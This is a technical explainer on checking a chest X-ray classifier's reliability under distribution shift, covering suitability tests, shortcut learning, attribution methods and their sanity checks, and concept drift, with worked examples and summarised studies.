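Suppose p averages 0.915 over 1,000 old images and 0.895 over 1,000 new ones, both standard deviations are 0.2, and the margin is 0.05. Then t is 0.03 / 0.0089, or about 3.4. The filter returns "suitable" because t is above 1.65, the limit for a 5% error rate. With only 50 new images, t would be about 1.0 and the filter would return "inconclusive".

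The 5% error rate holds only if the estimated probabilities are right on average at both places. Let Δ be the average estimated probability minus the true accuracy. Pouget and colleagues correct the margin for these errors:

corrected margin = m + Δ_old − Δ_new

If the filter's accuracy estimate is correct for the old images but 4 points too high for the new hospital, the corrected margin is 0.05 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.01. In the example with 1,000 new images, t becomes −1.1 and the result changes to "inconclusive". This is a better result because the true accuracy at the new hospital is 85.5%, a drop of 6 points.

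The filter was tested with m set to 0 and no correction. The false positive rate is the share of cases whose accuracy was too low that the filter called suitable.

| Data | Correct decisions | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images from other laboratory batches | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Toxic comments, by demographic group | 93.3% | 0.2% |

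On the satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. This result covers about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but those experiments reuse three networks and 46 groups of images, so they are far from independent. The 95% interval for the false positive rate on cell images is plus or minus 8.8 points, so the true rate could be above 5%. ATC also did well on all three datasets in ODP-Bench, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98. The filter uses signals similar to ATC's, and Pouget and colleagues did not test it on the tissue slides or chest X-rays where ATC failed.

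A margin of 0 also makes the test stricter than most hospitals would want, because the new accuracy must be at least as high as the old. In a smaller experiment with a margin of 5 points, Pouget and colleagues found more false positives on new satellite images because the filter was poorly calibrated there. Using all 12 signals brought little benefit on these images, since energy alone gave the same share of correct decisions, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. But a poorly chosen signal can make the test much less reliable. The standard deviation of the logits, used alone, had a false positive rate of 81%.

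The filter covers covariate shift but not label shift, so a winter rise in pneumonia could make its result wrong. It also compares average accuracy, so it could miss the errors on portable-scanner images. Correcting the margin requires correct labels for some of the new hospital's images, and Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled set from time to time. If the true accuracy is about 85%, it can be estimated to within 5 percentage points from 200 labelled images. This uncertainty is as large as the margin in the example, and it carries over into the correction.

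## Attribution tests of what the classifier relies on

Even an exact accuracy figure for the fourth hospital would not show how the classifier reaches its correct answers. A classifier that relies on hospital A's marker gets many images right for a reason unrelated to the lungs. Two studies of chest X-rays found that real classifiers did something similar.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table shows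 the models' AUROCs, which measure how well they rank images with pneumonia above images without it.

| Training images | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources did much better on the pooled images than on either source alone. This is possible because of the pairs of images that the pooled AUROC compares. If the test images have the same prevalences as the whole collection, about 73% of these pairs match a pneumonia from Mount Sinai with an image without pneumonia from NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same source, and the program does no better than chance.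 Its AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program, and it scored 0.861 without using the images.

A network can easily learn where an image comes from. One trained for this purpose identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but it did not need them. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

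The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

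To test whether networks exploit differences in prevalence between sources, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, but the prevalence within each source varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on pooled images | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
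| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled result rose as the source became a better predictor of pneumonia, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the networks worse at Indiana, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.07 to 0.10. In the first table, the network trained on both sources had the highest AUROC at Indiana, so it may still have been the best of the three to use there, even though its pooled result was misleading.

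### COVID-19 classifiers

In the first year of the pandemic, many researchers reported highly accurate COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several of these papers. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH, so every difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The positive and negative images in their second dataset also came from separate collections, but all were from one region of Spain, which made this dataset seem safer.

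DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of the two datasets and tested them on both. The AUROCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the training dataset, but 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The gap remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Differing definitions of "positive" were therefore an unlikely cause, and shortcuts were the best remaining explanation.

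Some of the accuracy that remained at new hospitals could also come from shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in images from those hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a classifier can use it at both, and testing on a held-out hospital will not reveal this. DeGrave and colleagues infer that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance, but they did not measure how much of the external accuracy came from such shared shortcuts.

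A team can look for some shortcuts before it trains anything. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If the sharpness classifier can separate positive from negative images, a network could use sharpness as a shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. Because this check only identifies shortcuts that are available, the team still has to test which ones its own network uses.

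### Heat maps from gradients

Most attribution methods give every pixel or region of an image a number for its contribution to the prediction, and display the numbers as a heat map. The simplest number is a gradient like the one in ODIN, but for the logit instead of the log confidence. If S is the pneumonia logit and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then

gradient attribution of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

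The gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a marker of brightness x adds 4 × min(x, 1) to the logit. At a brightness of 2 the marker adds 4, but the gradient with respect to x is 0, because making the marker slightly brighter doesn't change the logit.

Integrated gradients avoid this by following the image as it fades in from a baseline b, often a black picture:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the way from b to x

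As the marker brightens from 0 to 2, the gradient is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. Multiplying this average by the change in brightness gives an attribution of 2 × 2 = 4, which is how much the marker added to the logit. The attributions of all the pixels sum to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's.

The attributions depend on the baseline, however. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so black pixels get no attribution even if the diagnosis depends on them. DeGrave and colleagues used a variant called Expected Gradients, which averages over many real images as baselines. Their maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

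Two other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the image with added noise. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

Grad-CAM uses the maps in the last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values. Suppose one map responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to bright letters and has a weight of 2. If a patch in the lung activates the first map at 3 and a marker in the corner activates the second at 2, the heat map shows 1.5 at the lung and 4 at the corner. The heat map is blurry because each cell in the layer covers many pixels, such as a 32 × 32 square when the layer is 7 × 7 and the image is 224 × 224 pixels.

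### A Shapley calculation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the prediction. The method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each feature changes the prediction.

An image might have a hazy patch, hospital A's marker and the contrast typical of A's scanner. In this example, the classifier has learned that patients at A are often ill, and it can recognise A from either the marker or the contrast alone.

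| Features present | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Patch only | 0.40 |
| Marker, contrast or both | 0.40 |
| Patch with marker, contrast or both | 0.90 |

The three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order | Patch adds | Marker adds | Contrast adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, marker, contrast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Patch, contrast, marker | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Marker, patch, contrast | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
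| Marker, contrast, patch | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Contrast, patch, marker | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Contrast, marker, patch | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Apart from rounding, the values sum to the rise from 0.10 to 0.90, which is 0.80. The marker and the contrast carry the same information and together account for 0.37 of that rise, nearly as much as the patch, although the patch looks like the main reason for the diagnosis when each value is read separately.

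Three features have eight combinations, but 49 image regions have over 500 trillion, so practical methods use a sample or an approximation. They also need something to replace an absent feature, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline.

### Changing the suspected feature

A heat map indicates which features a classifier may be using. The team can test whether it relies on a feature by masking it, replacing it or inserting it into images that lack it, and measuring how the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this after their maps highlighted the markers and the shoulders. The table gives the output as the probability of COVID-19, p, and as log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

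| Change to the image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the marker of a positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 49.8% |
| Positive image gets the marker of a negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Any edit to an image may change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If r of these have a larger effect than the real edit, the p-value is (r + 1)/1,001. No random patch lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did. The p-values for the other two edits imply that only four random patches raised the output more.

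None of the three edits changed the label at a threshold of 50%, so a team that counted only changed labels would have missed all three. Each example also comes from a single image, and a team needs many images to find out how often a feature matters.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a suitable measure, the spurious score, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that lack the feature and that the classifier does not assign to the class in question, insert the feature, and measure the share that switch to that class. Suppose the X-ray team inserts A's marker into 400 images from the other hospitals that the classifier labels "normal" or "other finding". If 60 switch to "pneumonia", the score is 0.15. If a different letter in the same place makes only 6 switch, the effect comes mostly from A's marker rather than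 the edit itself. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a feature if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1. They chose these thresholds to get clear cases for an experiment, so a hospital should probably worry at scores well below 0.85.

A test that changes one feature at a time can miss overlapping shortcuts. In the Shapley example, masking the marker leaves the probability at 0.90 because the contrast still identifies the hospital. Masking only the contrast also changes nothing, but masking both lowers the probability to 0.40. A real X-ray may have dozens of features that can substitute for one another in this way, given how many regions revealed the source in the pneumonia study.

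A black rectangle masking the marker may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the marker is gone. Replacing the marker with plain background or another hospital's marker is usually safer.

DeGrave and colleagues also altered whole images, using generative networks trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but often also changed the markers and the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes together were enough to reverse a diagnosis, but the test does not show how much each one contributed.

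### Testing the attribution methods

A convincing heat map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some methods produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and uses neither a trained network nor any labels. They proposed two tests:

1. **Parameter randomisation.** Replace the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and compute the map again after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change.
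2. **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with the original network's. A map that depends on the relation between images and labels should change.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks up |
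| Guided Backprop | Hardly changes | Still highlights most of the object |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | Looks similar, but many signs change |

The integrated-gradient maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but dropped to about zero when they included them. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the brightness of the image. Someone who judges these maps by eye could easily accept one as an explanation even when the network has learned nothing.

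*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticised the tasks because, if each picture shows a single object, a sensible map will highlight that object whatever the network has learned. It used pictures of several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient then passed, so Guided Backprop's earlier failure was partly a product of the test. The paper still accepts that an explanation must depend on the model.

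The X-ray team can run the parameter test on its own network in an afternoon. An attribution method that fails the test is useless for finding shortcuts, but passing shows only that its output depends on the network's weights. The method may still highlight the wrong features.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The 2022 study measured whether explanations would help someone find a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared these networks with clean ones that did not use the shortcuts. The table shows results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the networks estimated bone age. The scores measure how visually similar two maps are. By the study's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity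 and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

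The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also tend to highlight it when the network ignores it, with scores that are not much lower (second row). On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the clean network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). A marker highlighted on a heat map is a reason to run an intervention test, but without that test it is only weak evidence that the network uses a shortcut.

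The last row applies to a team that does not know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. Three of the methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks, but this is little help in practice because the team would have no clean network for comparison and the images would not contain the tag. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

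In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chose in advance, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

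| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the shortcut model, but they did not reject it. Only people given both a warning and TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. Even if that is right, people looking at a method's maps may not tell apart models that the method can in principle distinguish.

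### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly plant a shortcut of adjustable strength and check whether the attributions follow it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used photographs of dogs, ships and cars, and varied how often a patch appeared in training. As the patch became more common, networks labelled more patched ships as dogs, and a growing share of the most highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) ran a similar test using attributions to concepts instead of pixels. As networks relied more on a planted shortcut, their accuracy on clean images and the attributions to real concepts fell together, with a correlation of 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes.

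Both results concern the researchers' own methods and shortcuts they had planted themselves. A correlation also ignores scale. If accuracy on clean images dropped by 40 points and the attributions by 1%, the correlation could still be 0.85, but nobody would notice the change in attribution by looking at a single map.

Other methods replace inspection by eye with statistics over many images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of three models with permutation tests. This suits markers and tokens, which tend to appear in the same place. The paper also describes earlier work that grouped similar heat maps to find recurring strategies, without anyone having to name a suspected shortcut first. For the X-ray team, a cluster of maps that all highlight one corner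 would be worth investigating. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several shortcuts at once and examines them by masking parts of the input and suppressing features inside the network. This approach deals more directly with overlapping cues.

### What a passed test shows

If the team inserts A's marker into 400 images and no prediction changes, they can be 95% confident that the marker changes fewer than about 1% of predictions on images of this kind. This result applies only to that marker, that kind of image and the network tested, so a retrained network needs a new test.

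Heat maps that highlight the lungs support a weaker conclusion, because they show where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could recognise the scanner from the image grain in the lungs and still produce a map that looks right to a radiologist.

A complete list of the features a classifier uses would not give its accuracy, because a network can use the right part of an image and still classify it wrongly. Some shortcuts may also keep working at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detects the tube may stay accurate wherever doctors use tubes, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. An accuracy test at the fourth hospital could fail to reveal this if most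 of its positive images showed treated patients, but an intervention test that removed the tubes from the images would reveal it.

### Why a detector flagged an image

The same questions apply to the detection score. If the score flags an X-ray from the fourth hospital, the radiologist would like to know whether the anatomy or the scanner caused the flag.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, explain a detector's decisions through concepts, which are directions in the network's internal features. An image's score on a concept is the inner product of its features with that direction. In their main example, a classifier labels several photographs "dolphin" and an energy detector flags some of them as out-of-distribution. Two learned concepts, which people might describe as dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea,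 account for much of the difference between the flagged and accepted photographs. The detector accepts photographs whose concept scores are close to the average for in-distribution dolphin photographs and flags those whose scores differ strongly.

For the X-ray team, an explanation might look like this:

| Concept | Average for familiar pneumonias | Flagged image |
|---|---|---|
| Rib edges | 0.80 | 0.78 |
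| Hazy lung | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Coarse grain | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The flagged image shows ordinary anatomy with unusual grain, so it is probably a familiar diagnosis from an unfamiliar scanner. If many flagged images show the same pattern, the team may do better to adapt the classifier to the scanner than to refer every image.

An explanation is worth reading only if the concepts capture what the detector uses. Choi and colleagues check this by rebuilding the network's features from the concept scores alone and running the detector on the result:

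detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82, completeness is (0.82 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.80. The method also requires the concept scores of flagged and accepted images to be clearly separate. In the experiments, concepts learned to explain the classifier could not simply be reused for the detector, while concepts learned for both purposes worked for several kinds of detector. Learning these shared concepts requires a collection of OOD images, and people have to name the concepts afterwards.

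### Comparing attributions between old and new data

A two-sample test on the images can flag a difference that the classifier does not use. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes comparing attributions instead. He calls a difference between the explanations of predictions on training data and on new data an explanation shift. A team can test for it by computing attributions for old and new inputs with the same model, then training a domain classifier on those attributions.

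A simple classifier might score each X-ray using a weighted sum of three independent measurements. Lung haziness and heart width each have a weight of 2, and grain has a weight of 0. The Shapley value of a measurement is then its weight times its difference from the training average.

| Change at the new hospital | Inputs | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain rises by 1 | Change | Same | Same |
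| Haziness rises by 0.5 and heart width falls by 0.5 | Change | Same | Change by +1 and −1 |

A test on the inputs raises an alarm in both cases, including the harmless one, and a test on the predictions raises one in neither. Only the attributions distinguish the two cases. They also show which measurements are responsible, something that a domain classifier trained on raw images does not show directly.

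Mougan Navarro compared this approach with methods based on the data distributions, using synthetic data and real tables such as census records, and found that explanation shift was the more sensitive indicator of changes in how a model behaves. This evidence comes from tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. What a pixel shows varies from one image to the next, so the X-ray team would have to compare attributions to regions or concepts, such as the share that falls outside the lungs. An explanation shift also doesn't show whether accuracy has changed. For example, the new patients in the second row of the table may have hazier lungs and narrower hearts, and the classifier may be right about all of them.

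Attribution tests, like the other checks on unlabelled images, cannot detect a change in the criterion for pneumonia, because attributions depend only on the input and the model.

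## How concept drift changes which checks matter

A short proof shows why attribution tests and the other checks on unlabelled images all miss a revised criterion for pneumonia.

### Why unlabelled checks fail

Let s(x) be any number computed from an image x and a fixed classifier, such as an energy, a distance to the nearest training images or the share of an attribution that falls on the lungs. The probability that the score exceeds a threshold t is

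P(s(X) > t) = Σ over all images x of P(x) × [1 if s(x) > t, otherwise 0]

P(Y|X) does not appear in this formula, so if P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, the probability stays the same at every threshold. The whole distribution of the score therefore stays the same.

The proof also applies to checks on whole samples. The probability of drawing a particular set of n independent images is P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ), which does not depend on the labels. A p-value, a domain classifier's accuracy or an estimate from average thresholded confidence (ATC) therefore has the same distribution before and after the change. A test with a 5% false alarm rate still raises an alarm 5% of the time, however many images the team collects.

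Accuracy does depend on P(Y|X):

accuracy = Σ over all images x of P(x) × P(Y = predicted label for x | x)

Suppose the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 X-rays correctly. The radiologists then stop counting small faint patches as pneumonia. Under the new criterion, 60 of the 950 correct labels become wrong, and the 50 errors are still errors.

| | Old criterion | Revised criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 950 | 890 |
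| Errors | 50 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Average confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Images above the detection threshold | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy estimated by ATC | 95% | 95% |

The number of errors has more than doubled, but every detection score is unchanged because the images and the network are the same.

The proof requires P(X) to stay fixed, but in practice P(X) may change at the same time as P(Y|X). If the hospital buys a new scanner in the month it revises the criterion, a two-sample test may raise an alarm. The scanner would have caused that alarm even without the revision, and a team that adapted the classifier to the scanner might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

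The team can use monthly totals to spot possible concept drift with little work. If all 60 relabelled images used to count as pneumonia, the share of pneumonia in the radiologists' reports might fall from 30% to 24% in winter, while the classifier's share stays the same. A real fall in pneumonia would lower both shares. This comparison doesn't require matching reports to individual images, but it still needs the reports as labels, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

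### Which checks detect which shifts

The table compares the checks for each kind of shift on its own. The last column assumes that P(X) stays fixed.

| Check | Semantic shift | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old held-out data | No | No | No | No |
| Detection score | Yes, if unknown classes produce unusual features or low confidence | Often, but the classifier may label the flagged images correctly | Rarely, because each image still looks familiar | No |
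| Two-sample test | Yes, if unknown images are common enough | Yes, with enough images | Yes, with enough images, if the classes look different | No |
| Label-free accuracy estimate | Unreliable | Yes, if confidence falls in step with accuracy | Only if the method assumes label shift | No |
| Attribution test | No | Only whether predictions depend on a feature that will change | No | Only whether predictions depend on a feature whose meaning may change |
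| Recent labels from the place of use | Yes, if labellers can answer "none of these" | Yes | Yes, if the sample is random | Yes, if labellers use the current criterion |
| Backtest on dated labels | Only if similar inputs arrived in the past | Only if similar changes happened in the past | Only if the data cover such changes in prevalence | Only if the criterion changed in the past and the archive keeps the labels given at the time |

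A team that expects only covariate shift can reasonably use unlabelled images to decide what to label. If it also expects concept drift, it needs labels for a random sample, including images that closely resemble the training data.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden if the whole department adopts the revised criterion on 1 April. It is gradual if radiologists adopt it one by one over six months, so that the label of a faint patch depends on who reads the image. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) calls the length of this transition the drift width. Drift is recurring if an old rule returns, for example if radiologists treat faint patches as pneumonia every winter but not in summer.

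With sudden drift, such as a change in a diagnostic criterion, the team often knows the date in advance. Before that date, it can ask radiologists to relabel the affected images in its old test set under the new criterion, then measure how much the classifier's performance drops.

Gradual drift is easier to miss. If accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 89% over six months, it drops only 1 percentage point a month, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of a few hundred images. The team should compare each month's accuracy with the accuracy at release, since that gap reaches 6 points by the sixth month.

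Recurring drift makes it risky to discard old data. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* notes that a system needs to store what it learned earlier so it can reuse that knowledge when the old pattern returns. A classifier retrained only on winter labels would start making mistakes again in spring.

### Recent labels and splits by time

Adding old images to a test set may help under covariate shift, because their labels remain correct, but under concept drift those labels can be wrong. Suppose the team has 1,000 test images from each of the past five years, and the revised criterion applied only in the last year. A classifier that follows the old criterion is 95% accurate on the first four years' images and 89% accurate on the last year's. Its accuracy on all 5,000 is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 89 = 93.8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. The margin for the last year's images alone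 is wider, at about 1.9 points, but the figure for all 5,000 overstates accuracy under the revised criterion by about 5 points.

A random split also hides the problem, because the classifier has learned from some labels made under the new criterion. With a split by time, the team trains the classifier and chooses its settings on images from before a cutoff date, then tests it on later ones.

A single cutoff date may fall just before a revision or in a quiet period, so a repeated backtest uses several. For each cutoff, the team trains a new classifier on the data available at that date, then measures its accuracy in each later period.

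### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied both designs to six tasks from five datasets. Its main test uses one cutoff per task. For example, networks learned to classify yearbook portraits as male or female from photographs taken before 1970 and were tested on later ones. The other test, Eval-Stream, is a repeated backtest that updates the model at each point in time and tests it on the next few periods.

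The table shows results for ordinary training with one cutoff. The earlier-period figures come from images or records that the researchers held out of training. Mortality results are AUROCs × 100, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Earlier period | Later period | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female, from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
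| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category, from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Research field, from preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the earlier score. The figures also don't show how common such drops are, because they cover only datasets where performance fell substantially. The researchers also left out sudden changes.

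Averages over the later period can hide bad years. The yearbook classifier's accuracy averaged 79.5% but was 63.1% in the worst period. The classifier was also more accurate on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so accuracy does not always fall as the time gap grows.

Wild-Time does not separate concept drift from other shifts. Yearbook portraits changed in hairstyle and fashion, which is mostly covariate shift. The preprint titles are closer to concept drift. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that was once used mainly in computer security but became more common in machine learning, so the same words came to indicate a different field.

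None of the other 12 training methods consistently did better than ordinary training. One that aligned the network's features across periods raised the mortality AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on preprint titles from 45.9% to 42.3%. Methods that trained on the years in sequence raised preprint-title accuracy to about 50%, probably because they gave more weight to recent examples, but scored about 10 points below ordinary training on satellite images. A later paper, *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), addresses shifts over time in tabular data with a model that learns from examples supplied along with its input.

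### How often the relation itself changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of a drop in accuracy comes from changes in P(Y|X). They used five tabular datasets from the US census and from records of taxi journeys and road accidents, and tested 22 training methods with more than 86,000 combinations of settings. Concept drift is also a change in P(Y|X), but it happens over time, whereas most of their comparisons are between places.

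To separate the causes, they used a method that compares the old and new places on inputs common to both. A hypothetical calculation shows how it works:

| Inputs | Correct labels from | Accuracy | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix at the old place | Old place | 90% | |
| Inputs common to both places | Old place | 88% | P(X) |
| Inputs common to both places | New place | 80% | P(Y\|X) |
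| Usual mix at the new place | New place | 79% | P(X) |

Accuracy falls by 11 points, and 8 of them come from the change in P(Y|X), which is about 73% of the loss.

Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places or times. In 87.2% of these, a change in P(Y|X) explained more than half of the loss. The table shows the seven pairs that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined most closely. The R² column shows how closely the models' source and target accuracies fit a straight line.

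| Prediction | Source and target | Accuracy drop in points | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
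| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017, New York | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the younger-to-older shift artificially as an example of covariate shift. The only pair in the table that compares two dates is also mostly covariate shift. The study is therefore good evidence that P(Y|X) often differs between places, but not that such differences are the main cause of performance losses over time.

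The accuracy line fits poorly when P(Y|X) changes a lot. Among models trained on Californian data, high accuracy in California only weakly predicted high accuracy in Puerto Rico. A team facing such a change would need labelled target data even to choose between its models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that missing information causes many of these changes. Income, for example, depends on more than the recorded education, occupation and working hours. They trained one model on each place's labels and looked for groups of people for whom the two models' predictions disagreed. This identified college-educated people in fields such as business and education. The researchers suspected that language mattered, so they added a column for English proficiency. The drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but the same column brought no significant improvement in South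 Dakota. Adding 250 labelled examples from the affected group to the training data also helped more than adding 250 random ones from Puerto Rico. The researchers present this analysis as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

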